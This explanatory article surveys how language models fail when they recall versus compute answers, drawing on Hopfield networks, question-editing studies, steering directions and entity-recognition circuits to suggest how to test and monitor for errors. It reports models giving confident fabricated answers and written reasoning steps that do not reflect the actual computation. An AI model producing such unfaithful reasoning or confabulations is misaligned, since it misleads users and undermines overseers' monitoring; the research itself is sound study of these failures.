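# How memorisation-based and reasoning-based AI models fail, and where to monitor for each kind of error

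## Lookup and inference in a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. A language model is a neural network trained in this way to continue text. It can answer a question by recalling something stored in its weights or by computing the answer. With no document to consult, it has to recall the capital of France, but it has to compute the sum of two long numbers that never appeared together in its training text. The two methods fail in different ways, and a check that catches errors in one may miss errors in the other.

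Lookup means answering by retrieving an association that the weights store for that particular item. Inference means answering by applying a procedure that works across many inputs, including ones that training never covered. The terms "memorisation-based" and "reasoning-based" describe these processes rather than two kinds of model, since most language models use both, often within one answer. For example, to find how many years apart two composers were born, a model has to retrieve two dates and then subtract.

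Google DeepMind's interpretability team distinguishes memorisation from generalisation by how much old examples help with new ones. In a pure memorisation task, old examples provide nothing useful beyond base rates. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers, for instance, doesn't help a model name Donovan Mitchell's team. In a generalisation task, rules learned from old examples also apply to new ones. Many tasks fall in between. The team gives the example of English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a learner still has to memorise "children".

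*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar range for language models. Verbatim recitation, which means reproducing a training passage word for word, is at one end. Fact recall, which means answering a factual question from the weights alone, is further along because the model stores a specific item, such as "Paris is the capital of France", but can use it in wordings that were not in its training data. Arithmetic combines general rules with sums the model may have stored, and in the paper's measurements it behaved more like recitation than fact recall did. Reasoning over supplied text, where the prompt contains the facts the model needs, is at the other end.

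The same training run can produce both lookup and inference. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) defined memorisation as whatever a network does when it trains on random data, since random data contain no rule to find. They trained a small image classifier 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for one pass through the data, and recorded its mistakes. On real images, the network got many of the same examples right, or wrong, in nearly every run, which suggests that some examples fit a shared pattern and others do not. On random inputs, the differences in how often it got each example right looked like chance. They concluded more broadly that networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorise afterwards.

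### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are arranged in a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model holds a vector called the hidden state. Each layer computes new hidden states from those of the layer below. The last layer turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

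A model's confidence can be measured by how much probability it gives the tokens in its answer, or by how often it gives the same answer across repeated samples. A confident wrong retrieval is a lookup that returns a false answer with high probability and little variation across samples.

Some inference happens entirely within the layers, and some happens in a chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next. In error propagation, a later step uses a wrong one and the final answer comes out wrong. In a silent bypass, the model reaches the right answer without using a corrupted written step, so the written steps are a poor guide to the computation that produced the answer.

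Researchers study a network's internals mainly with ablation and probes. Ablation means switching off part of the network (a unit, a layer, a module, or a direction in the hidden state or the weights) to see what the model can no longer do. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as "this answer will be wrong", from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that the model uses it usually takes an intervention such as ablation. A monitor is any check that flags a likely error, whether it uses hidden states, written steps, repeated samples or outside sources.

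### Two adders

Two simple adders illustrate the difference between lookup and inference. Adder A stores a table of 100 entries, one for each one-digit sum from 0+0 to 9+9. Adder B counts upwards on a dial marked 0 to 9 instead of storing sums, and a carry rule writes a 1 in the tens place whenever the dial passes from 9 back to 0. While both are intact, they give the same 100 correct answers, so nobody could tell them apart from those answers alone.

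Deleting ten entries from A breaks exactly ten sums, which leaves it 90% accurate. Breaking B's carry rule breaks the 45 sums that reach ten or more, which leaves it 55% accurate. These scores are hardly a fair comparison of lookup and inference, because A lost a tenth of its table and B lost its only rule for carrying. If A lost 45 entries, it would also be 55% accurate.

Whether a model degrades gracefully also depends on which part is damaged and whether the score tracks individual items or an average. As the deletions mount, A's average accuracy declines gracefully, in a straight line, but each individual sum goes from right to missing in one step. If B's carry rule still works half the time, B's average accuracy is 77.5%, and each of the 45 affected sums still comes out right on about half of attempts.

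Whether the user can see that A has failed depends on how A handles a missing entry. If it returns a blank, the user sees the failure. If it returns the nearest stored entry, it answers 7+8 with 14, the stored answer to 7+7. It does so every time, and nothing in the output shows that the answer is a substitute. The nearest-neighbour method also answers a query from the most similar stored examples, and Arpit and colleagues give it as the prototypical case of memorisation.

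B also gives no warning, and without its carry rule it returns 5 for 7+8. All 45 of its wrong answers are ten too low, which makes each one smaller than both of the digits being added, so a simple check for such answers catches every error. The same check misses A's answer of 14. Fixing the carry rule corrects all 45 sums, while A needs each of its ten entries restored.

B also has an intermediate result, the carry, that an inspector could read, while A has none. A Google DeepMind team met this difficulty in a real model, Pythia 2.8B. They isolated five layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that could look up the sports of 1,500 athletes, but they could not explain how the layers did it. They attribute this to pure lookup having no meaningful intermediate steps. Over any finite set of inputs, one can describe each neuron as a lookup table and the network's output as the sum of those tables.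 When a network generalises, some of the tables also have a more useful description, such as "detects a vertical edge", but when it only memorises, none of them do. If they are right, a monitor for lookup will seldom find a wrong step to flag and will have to rely on other signals.

### Graceful degradation and false memories

Adder A is unrealistic in that it stores each item in its own place, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for many items. Neural-network researchers took up the idea of graceful degradation in their work on this kind of distributed memory. Graceful degradation means that performance falls gradually as damage grows, instead of collapsing. Thomas and McClelland (2023) trace the observation to Karl Lashley, whose data from the 1920s appeared to show that the decline in the brain's performance depended only on the amount of damage. In the 1980s, researchers who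 modelled thought as the joint activity of many simple units promoted graceful degradation as an advantage of their networks.

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described the best-known memory of this type. It has $N$ neurons, each either on or off, and a memory is a pattern of ons and offs. To store a set of patterns, one computes a connection strength for every pair of neurons $i$ and $j$:

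$$T_{ij} = \sum_s (2V_i^s - 1)(2V_j^s - 1)$$

Here $V_i^s$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is on in pattern $s$ and 0 if it is off. Each pattern adds 1 to the connection between two neurons when they match and subtracts 1 when they differ. To retrieve a memory, one sets the neurons to a partial or garbled version of it and lets them update one at a time. Each neuron switches on if its summed input is positive and off if it is negative. The network's energy, $E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} T_{ij}V_iV_j$, never rises during this process, so the network eventually settles into a stable state. To illustrate the aim, Hopfield suggested that the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to recover a full physics citation.

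This is lookup, because the test patterns were random and there was no rule to learn. Hopfield claimed that this lookup fails softly, and his noise analysis showed the error rate rising slowly as more connections fail. This history contradicts the common belief that lookup is the brittle process.

Storing too many patterns makes recall unreliable. When the network recalls a stored pattern, the input pushing each neuron toward its correct state has size $N/2$, and the other patterns add random noise of about $\sqrt{(n-1)N/2}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $n$ is the number of patterns. With 100 neurons and five patterns, the noise flips a given neuron about once in 5,000 cases. With fifteen patterns, it does so in about 3 cases in 100, and each flipped neuron then disturbs the others. In Hopfield's simulations, five patterns were almost always stable. With fifteen, about half settled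 within five errors of the original, and the rest drifted to a state quite different from it.

*Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) puts the theoretical storage limit of a Hopfield network at roughly 0.14 patterns per neuron. Past that limit, according to *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025), "spurious states", which are stable but were never stored, abruptly replace nearly all the learned memories. By contrast, the same network's memory degrades gradually when it loses connections.

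A spurious state is, fairly literally, a false memory. A network can have some while its stored memories still work. When Hopfield started a 30-neuron network with five memories from random positions, about 85% of runs ended in a stored memory and 10% in a stable state of no obvious meaning. Five memories in 30 neurons is slightly above the theoretical limit of 0.14 patterns per neuron, but that limit describes very large networks. The network comes to rest in the same way whether it reaches a stored memory or a spurious state. Lower energy doesn't reliably identify the true memory either, because Amit and colleagues found that the stored patterns have the lowest energy only below about 0.05 patterns per neuron. Similar memories can also merge, as two patterns that differed in only ten places often did in a 100-neuron network.

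Hopfield found two ways to detect unfamiliar inputs. When he added a uniform threshold to the neurons, unfamiliar inputs made the network settle into the all-off state, which in effect marked them as unrecognised. He also loaded 500 patterns into 100 neurons, so that no stored memory was stable, and could still tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones most of the time, because the neurons changed state faster at the start on unfamiliar inputs. Reading that signal required a separate device that averaged over the whole network, which is close to what a probe does.

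Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, tested damage to a different network, which mapped 20 written words to 20 randomly chosen patterns of meaning through a middle layer of 20 units. After training, it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly on several words, but no word was lost completely, as an entry is from Adder A. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and 83 of them were exactly the meaning of some other word. Connections among the meaning units had cleaned up a noisy signal into the wrong word's pattern. A network can therefore degrade gracefully on average and still make confident errors in individual cases. Hinton and colleagues drew no sharp line between a genuine memory and a "confabulation", a pattern that is stable only because of how the network stored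 several others.

Their network could also be repaired. Noise on the connections cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, but retraining restored it much faster than the network had first learned. Accuracy also improved on words left out of the retraining, which could never happen with Adder A.

Recent work treats spurious states more favourably. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) finds them in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They appear as the training set grows and the model shifts from copying its examples to producing new images. In a toy version in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), a model trained on two points reproduces both, and stable states that match no training point first appear at nine points. That tutorial describes generalisation as a failure to store every data point. Whether spurious states cause the shift is an open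 question, and *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) does not claim that they do. Novelty alone does not show whether an output is a corrupted memory or the beginnings of a rule.

### The common expectation as hypotheses

The 1980s networks are evidence against the common expectation that lookup breaks under damage while inference degrades gracefully. Many people also expect lookup to fail confidently and inference to fail visibly, but this claim needs to be stated more precisely before it can be tested.

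The hypothesis is that lookup errors are confident, repeatable and specific to one item. A model that retrieves a false birthplace for one poet should assign it a high probability, repeat it when sampled again and still give other poets' birthplaces correctly. Evidence against this would include wrong retrievals that mostly have low probabilities or change between samples, and damage spread thinly over many facts, as in the word network.

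For inference, the hypothesis is that errors are scattered, grow with the number of steps and can be repaired. Adder B applies its carry rule once per column, so an occasional misfire is far more likely to spoil a twenty-column sum than a two-column one. A second run will probably slip in a different column, if it slips at all, so comparing the two runs exposes the error. But if the carry rule were missing altogether, Adder B would give the same wrong answer on every run. The hypothesis can therefore hold only for slips in carrying out a sound procedure. If a model consistently applies an unsound procedure, its errors will be as repeatable as false memories, and sampling it again will not reveal them.

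## How to tell whether an answer was looked up or worked out

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may have retrieved a false association, or it may be applying an unsound procedure. Asking the same question again can't distinguish these cases, but changing the question often can.

Some answers need no test, because the prompt contains nothing from which a model could derive them. The difficult cases are questions that a model could work out but that may also have appeared in its training data, such as published maths problems, riddles and exam papers. Anyone who can query a model can edit such a question and compare the answers, so this test comes first. Reading or altering hidden states requires access to the weights, and the results are harder to interpret.

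### Editing the question

A tester can change a detail in the question so that the correct answer changes too. A model that looks up the original answer will tend to repeat it, while a model that works through the question should give the new one. A tester can also reword the question without changing its answer. A model that works through the question should still answer correctly, but one that looks up the answer may fail if the lookup depends on the original wording.

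In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of edit to school maths problems in 11 languages. They tested three models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These models sometimes gave the right answer before writing any chain of thought. They might have computed it in their hidden states or seen the problem before. For each model and language, the researchers kept only the problems the model had solved this way at least once in ten attempts, and changed one number in each.

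Without a chain of thought, the models gave the old answer on 27–32% of the English problems and 37–52% of the Swahili ones, depending on the model. When they wrote out their steps, the rates fell to 16–25% in English and 19–22% in Swahili. The same model may therefore look up an answer when it has to reply at once and compute it when it can write out its steps, so a test result applies only to the setting tested.

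These percentages are upper limits on how often a model looked up the answer. About 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, and a problem counted as a match if any of ten attempts gave the old answer. A model can also reach the old answer through an arithmetic mistake.

On reworded English problems, the models were right 70% to 86% of the time without a chain of thought and at least 99% of the time with one. Failed lookup doesn't explain all of the errors, because Liu and colleagues had selected problems that each model had solved at least once in ten tries, and the models would get some of those wrong on a second run even with the original wording. A fair comparison needs that second run. Poor reading can also look like failed lookup, as with the smallest model, which solved 45% of the reworded Swahili problems without a chain of thought and only 35% with one.

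A model that still answers correctly after a question is reworded may have looked the answer up. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval that usually survives only small changes in wording. That describes verbatim recitation well, but a model that has stored a fact will probably answer correctly however the question is worded. A more informative test is to change the question so that the correct answer is different.

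Editing a well-known riddle can make a model answer it wrongly. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, altered 30 riddles to remove the trick, so that this cowboy leaves on Monday. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times on each version, with extended reasoning switched off. The models solved 84.9% of the originals but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A hundred human participants solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions, so the altered riddles were not simply harder.

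To check whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76), which is good evidence that the models remembered particular riddles.

A wrong answer to an edited question is evidence of lookup only if it matches the answer to the original question. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if there were a trick when there was none. A model that has learned that riddles contain tricks makes a faulty inference when it applies that general rule to a riddle without one.

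Familiar names may also trigger recall even when the prompt contains all the facts. In *MemoReason* (2026), models answered questions about documents, some with real entities and some with fictitious ones. When the correct answers changed along with the entities, every model reasoned less accurately over the fictitious documents. Six models showed significant drops of 4.7% to 7.2% on arithmetic questions, and five showed drops of 4.4% to 15.6% on questions about time. When the entities changed but the answers stayed the same, results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. Unfamiliar names therefore don't explain the whole effect, and some of the models' success on real documents probably came from recall.

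### Removing the evidence

Instead of changing a premise, a tester can delete one. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, did this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to infer the rules and translate new sentences. The Question Damage Score of an example sentence $j$ counts the questions that should become unanswerable without it:

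$$D_Q(j) = \left|\{\,q : \text{some word needed for question } q \text{ occurs only in example } j\,\}\right|$$

A word counts as needed if it appears both in the puzzle's examples and in the question or its official answer. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scored above zero.

The researchers made two damaged versions of each puzzle, one without its highest-scoring example and one without a random example. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 to answer "N/A" whenever the evidence was insufficient. Across the 106 damaged puzzles, GPT-5.4 never abstained on a puzzle it had answered in its original form. Gemini did so twice and Claude 21 times, but Claude's abstentions were split almost evenly between the random and the targeted deletions. This contradicts the expectation that inference fails visibly, since a model that has lost a premise will usually answer as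 if the premise were still there.

Gemini also judged separately whether each damaged puzzle could still be solved. On 21 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On one Cherokee puzzle, it scored 70% on the original and 90% on the damaged version.

Majmudar and Filatova are right not to conclude that Gemini had memorised the published answers. A deletion may affect only one or two questions, so correct answers to the others can keep the total score high. A model may also be able to work out the missing word. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti*, meaning "is", and the scoring treats two questions as unanswerable without it. But one of those questions asks for a translation of a sentence containing *hoti*, and the puzzle's word list supplies "king", "god" and "village". A careful solver could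 guess that the sentence means "The king is the village's god" and then use *hoti* in the other question. Gemini scored 88% on this puzzle both before and after the deletion, which may reflect good inference.

Removing every example gives a clearer signal. Without examples, the three models still matched between 15% and 27% of the official answers on average. Some of these matches may have come from clues in the questions, but many probably came from prior knowledge, which could be knowledge of the language rather than of the puzzle. Newly written puzzles would help to tell these two apart, because a model cannot have memorised their answers.

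### Reading and changing hidden states

Researchers with access to the weights can look for signs of lookup or inference inside the model. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proposed what they call linear reasoning features, or LiReFs. They used one set of questions that called mainly for reasoning and another that called mainly for memory. At each layer $l$, they took the hidden state $h^{(l)}(x)$ at the last token of each question $x$ and subtracted one average from the other:

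$$r^{(l)} = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{reasoning}} h^{(l)}(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{memory}} h^{(l)}(x)$$

In LLaMA3-8B, a question's position along one direction in the space of hidden states correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed. Coding questions, which call for both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle.

The researchers then added a multiple of this direction, $\alpha r^{(l)}$, to the hidden states of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights as they answered questions. A positive $\alpha$ pushed the model towards reasoning and a negative one towards memory. On the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, a push towards reasoning raised Gemma2-9B's score from 29.2% to 44.7%. On that test's memory questions, the opposite push raised its score from 37.5% to 50.1%. Other gains were much smaller, at 0.8 to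 4.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.8 to 2.2 points on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

Hong and colleagues also selected 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's rating. Shifting the hidden states to agree with the rating raised accuracy from zero to 21%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy started at zero and no disturbance could have lowered it.

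Their most useful result combined the intervention with edited questions. The researchers pushed the models away from reasoning and tested them on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which contains GSM8K problems with changed numbers and other details. Accuracy fell further on GSM-Symbolic, and a slight push improved accuracy on GSM8K a little. They infer that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were answering some of it from memory, which fits the results of editing numbers directly.

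The direction is hard to use as a test of a single answer because the reading is taken at the end of the question, before the model has produced anything. It may therefore show what kind of question the model received rather than how the model answers it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-0.6B with 400 maths and trivia questions of similar length. A single direction separated the two groups almost perfectly, but a simple classifier that used only the words in the questions also ranked a maths question above a trivia question in 99% of pairs. Vocabulary can therefore account for a good deal of the separation, though it can't alone explain the gains that Hong and colleagues got by changing hidden states.

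Nabi also compared the model with a version of it after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The direction still existed but had moved, and the cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Anyone monitoring a model with such a direction should therefore extract it again after further training. This was one small model, so the size of the shift may differ in other models.

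Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for separate circuits (groups of components that carry out a task) for recall and reasoning. Switching off the components they associated with recall cut recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%, while switching off those they associated with reasoning cut reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen components cut each by 2%.

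This neat pattern comes from a small experiment with 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, so a 15% drop amounts to four or five questions. The paper's summary claims a consistent pattern across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but the experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The summary also places recall in the early layers and reasoning in the later ones, whereas the paper's own cross-checked list assigns reasoning to layers 1, 2 and 18 and recall to 15 layers between 3 and 25. One of the sample reasoning questions states that Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model could answer that from memory and ignore the premises. At most, Fartale and colleagues show that the two processes may depend partly on different components.

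### When a model does both at once

All these tests are harder to interpret when a model both looks up and works out the answer to the same question. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that this can happen. They trained small models from scratch on data with some false answers, so that they would know which answers had to come from memory.

One model learned four-digit addition from 40,000 sums. The researchers gave 5% of them answers in which every digit was wrong, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. Another model learned to answer two-step questions about relationships, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" It had to identify Adam's mentor, whom the researchers call the bridge entity, and then the mentor's crush. Some of its training answers also named the wrong person.

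The addition model learned the rule before it learned the false answers. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the true answer to nearly all the falsely labelled sums, although those true answers were not in its training data. By the end of training, it reproduced the false answers almost perfectly and still got new sums right.

Du and colleagues then examined how the trained model processed a falsely labelled sum. They applied the model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer, which shows the token the model would rank highest if it stopped there. At layer 2, this gave the correct first digit about half the time and the false one about 10% of the time. By the final layer, it almost never gave the correct digit and nearly always gave the false one. In the relationship model, a probe could identify the correct person more than 30% of the time, against 5% by chance. A larger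 network that they trained on the same kind of sums, with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, also computed the correct digit before overwriting it.

The relationship model's memorised answers depended on identifying the mentor, although in principle the model could have gone straight from the question to the answer. When the researchers removed the mentor (the bridge entity) from the model's hidden states, its memorised answers got worse, though less so than its inferred ones.

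The addition model stored memorised answers largely as small changes to neurons that also did ordinary addition. For 3536 + 4028 (correct answer 7564), one neuron's activity fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, which helped the model output the false answer 6108. Restoring the neurons' earlier activity sharply weakened the memorised answers, while new sums stayed correct.

Removing a step of the inference can damage a memorised answer as well as an inferred one, so damage to an answer doesn't prove that the model inferred it. This makes internal tests much harder to interpret.

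Edits also become less conclusive, because a model might look up its answer to the original question and still compute the right answer to an edited one. Du and colleagues suggest that when a small change to the input stops a model from recalling a memorised answer, the general computation can take over. In one check, they gave the addition model the correct first digit of a falsely labelled sum, and it completed the rest correctly almost every time.

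These were small models on artificial tasks, and they wrote no chain of thought. The false answers also contradicted a rule the model had already learned. A false birthplace doesn't, so the hidden states may not contain the correct one.

### What the order of learning can show

Researchers can also check what a model learned first if they saved copies of it at different points in training. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked the words that GPT-2 small predicted after different verbs. The model began to treat verbs of giving differently from verbs of motion about 50 training steps before it distinguished the verbs within each group. In another pair of verb groups, both changes came at the same time. A simple learner that only counted words distinguished individual verbs before it distinguished the groups, and Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards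 abstraction.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a pure memoriser can produce the same order. Their simulated learner stored counts for each verb separately and shared nothing between verbs. It estimated the probability of word $t$ after verb $v$ as

$$\hat{P}_v(t) = \frac{c_{v,t} + k}{n_v + kV}$$

where $c_{v,t}$ is how often the learner has seen that word after the verb, $n_v$ is the number of observations for the verb and $V$ is the vocabulary size. A larger $k$ makes each observation count for less. When $k$ was 0.1 or lower, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of runs. When $k$ was 1, differences between groups appeared first in 70%.

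The reversal comes from how the two tests measure differences. The group test requires only that verbs in different groups differ more than verbs in the same group, however slightly, while the test for individual verbs requires differences above a fixed threshold. A learner that changes its estimates slowly can therefore pass the group test long before the individual-verb test, even with no abstract knowledge.

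This shows only that the order of learning can't settle whether GPT-2 memorises. The early success of Du's addition model is stronger evidence of inference, because a learner that shares nothing between items could not have correctly answered sums it had seen only with wrong answers. Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the distinction between memorisation and inference is always well defined. Some of what a model learns about "give" also applies to "sell", and a network may store it in the same weights as what is specific to "give".

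### A decision procedure

A tester who wants to know where a particular answer came from can work through these steps:

1. Check whether the prompt contains enough to derive the answer. If it doesn't, the model is recalling something or guessing.
2. Ask the unchanged question at least ten times, with a chain of thought if the model normally writes one. This gives a baseline for the other steps.
3. Make several edits that change the correct answer, and work out each new answer independently. If the original answer keeps coming back, the model is probably looking it up.
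4. Reword the original question. A clear fall below the baseline suggests that the model relies on the wording, provided it understands the new version. A stable score is consistent with either inference or fact recall.
5. Delete a necessary premise and check that nothing else in the prompt can replace it. If the model still gives the original answer, it is using prior knowledge or guessing.
6. With access to the weights, replace an intermediate result with a different one, such as one mentor with another. If the answer changes to the one that follows from the new mentor, the model is using that step. A mere drop in accuracy is not enough, because memorised answers can suffer too.

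If the model got the original question wrong, its answers to edited versions help show why. An unsound procedure gives wrong answers that change with the inputs, as Adder B does without its carry rule. If the model instead memorised a wrong answer, it should still get similar questions right.

The procedure cannot establish how the model produced the original answer. A correct reply to an edited question shows only that the model can work out answers of that kind. The procedure also cannot give a single verdict when lookup and inference both contribute, or when a long solution mixes them from step to step and one wrong token comes from a memorised pattern. A tester without access to the weights can use only the first five steps, which can provide evidence for or against lookup but cannot rule it out.

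## How a model retrieves a wrong fact with confidence

When a language model lacks the answer to a factual question, it can report this or give a false answer, depending partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. Some confident errors occur because the model recognises the name but hasn't stored the fact the user wants.

### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a recognition signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they excluded the rest. They acknowledge that this sorting is rough. A model may guess correctly about an unfamiliar film, or it may have stored facts about a film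 that they didn't ask for.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximately rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them correspond to something a person can name. For each feature $j$, Ferrando and colleagues measured how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and took the difference:

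$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A score of 1 means that the feature is active on every known name and on no unknown one. The researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of entity, to avoid features that recognised only athletes, for example. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One responded to known names, including "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown names, including "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

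The features also influence whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the "unknown" direction to its hidden states, it refused nearly all of them. The same change also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously refused to discuss.

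These pushes were about twice as large as the hidden states, so they show what the directions can do rather than what they normally do. To avoid this problem, the researchers also edited the weights so that no part of the model could write in the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the model does seem to use this direction when it declines to answer. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

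The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Chat training probably linked the "I don't know" response to a recognition signal the base model already had.

A familiar name makes a refusal less likely and also increases the flow of whatever the model associates with that name. In Gemma 2, some attention heads, components that move information between token positions, carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction weakened their attention to a known name, and adding the "known" direction strengthened it.

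### Answering without the fact

In 2025, researchers traced a more complete version of this circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a conversation, "can't answer" features are active by default. They stay active when a name is unfamiliar, and the model declines to answer. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, allowing the model to answer.

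When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, for example, the model responds with an apology that it has no definite record of him. But if it has to complete a plain sentence about the same unknown name outside a conversation, it answers "pickleball". For Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, and the model answers "basketball".

The researchers induced errors on both questions by changing the activity of the "known" features. Strengthening them on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with a word such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit is therefore probably only part of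 the mechanism.

The model made one error without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several "known" features were active, although more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer, as it already did for a less famous researcher. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the refusal, even though the model could not confidently retrieve a suitable paper.

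The false answer was the ImageNet paper, a famous paper from Karpathy's field. Like the errors of Adder A and the 1980s word network, it was a real stored item that belonged to something else. Because the paper exists, a user who checks only the title won't find the error.

A model's familiarity with a name seems to be a matter of degree. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion weights. Among well-known athletes, the model mostly declined questions about those with lower familiarity scores. Pushing its hidden states towards unfamiliarity raised refusals on well-known athletes to 100%, and pushing them the other way cut refusals on unknown and invented athletes to zero. A separate direction in a later layer could suppress refusals without changing the familiarity signal. A model can therefore answer a question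 about an unfamiliar name because its familiarity signal is too high, or because refusal is suppressed even though the signal is low.

That second failure is common on questions that have no available answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before a model starts its reply, it gives every token a score. They compared the highest score among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know":

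$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \text{answer}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \text{abstain}} z_t(x)$$

$z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$ on question $x$, and a positive $\Delta$ means the model leans towards answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. In every model, $\Delta$ tended to be lower on unanswerable questions, so the hidden states carried some information about the problem. But $\Delta$ was still positive on an average of 27% of these questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

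Nguyen and colleagues traced unsupported answers to the order in which parts of the network act. In the first two-thirds of the layers, components that favour answering outnumbered those that favour abstaining by at least two to one. The abstaining components mostly act later and often can't reverse the earlier push towards answering. Multiplying the answering components' output by ten nearly eliminated unnecessary refusals, but multiplying the abstaining components' output even by a thousand still left many unsupported answers.

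When Nguyen and colleagues removed the answering components, 31.7% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changed the other way. If these components simply pushed the model to answer, removing them should have made it abstain more. The researchers explain that the components also carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. That is plausible, but it means that "favours answering" is too simple a description of what the components do.

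The study also covers only unanswerable questions, and two of its three datasets test reading or reasoning over documents rather than recall. It is relevant to why a model fails to act on signs of missing information, but does not explain why a model gives a wrong answer when the right one is in its weights. Models also differ in their default response. Kazei found in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses unless something triggers an answer.

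### Missing facts and failed recall

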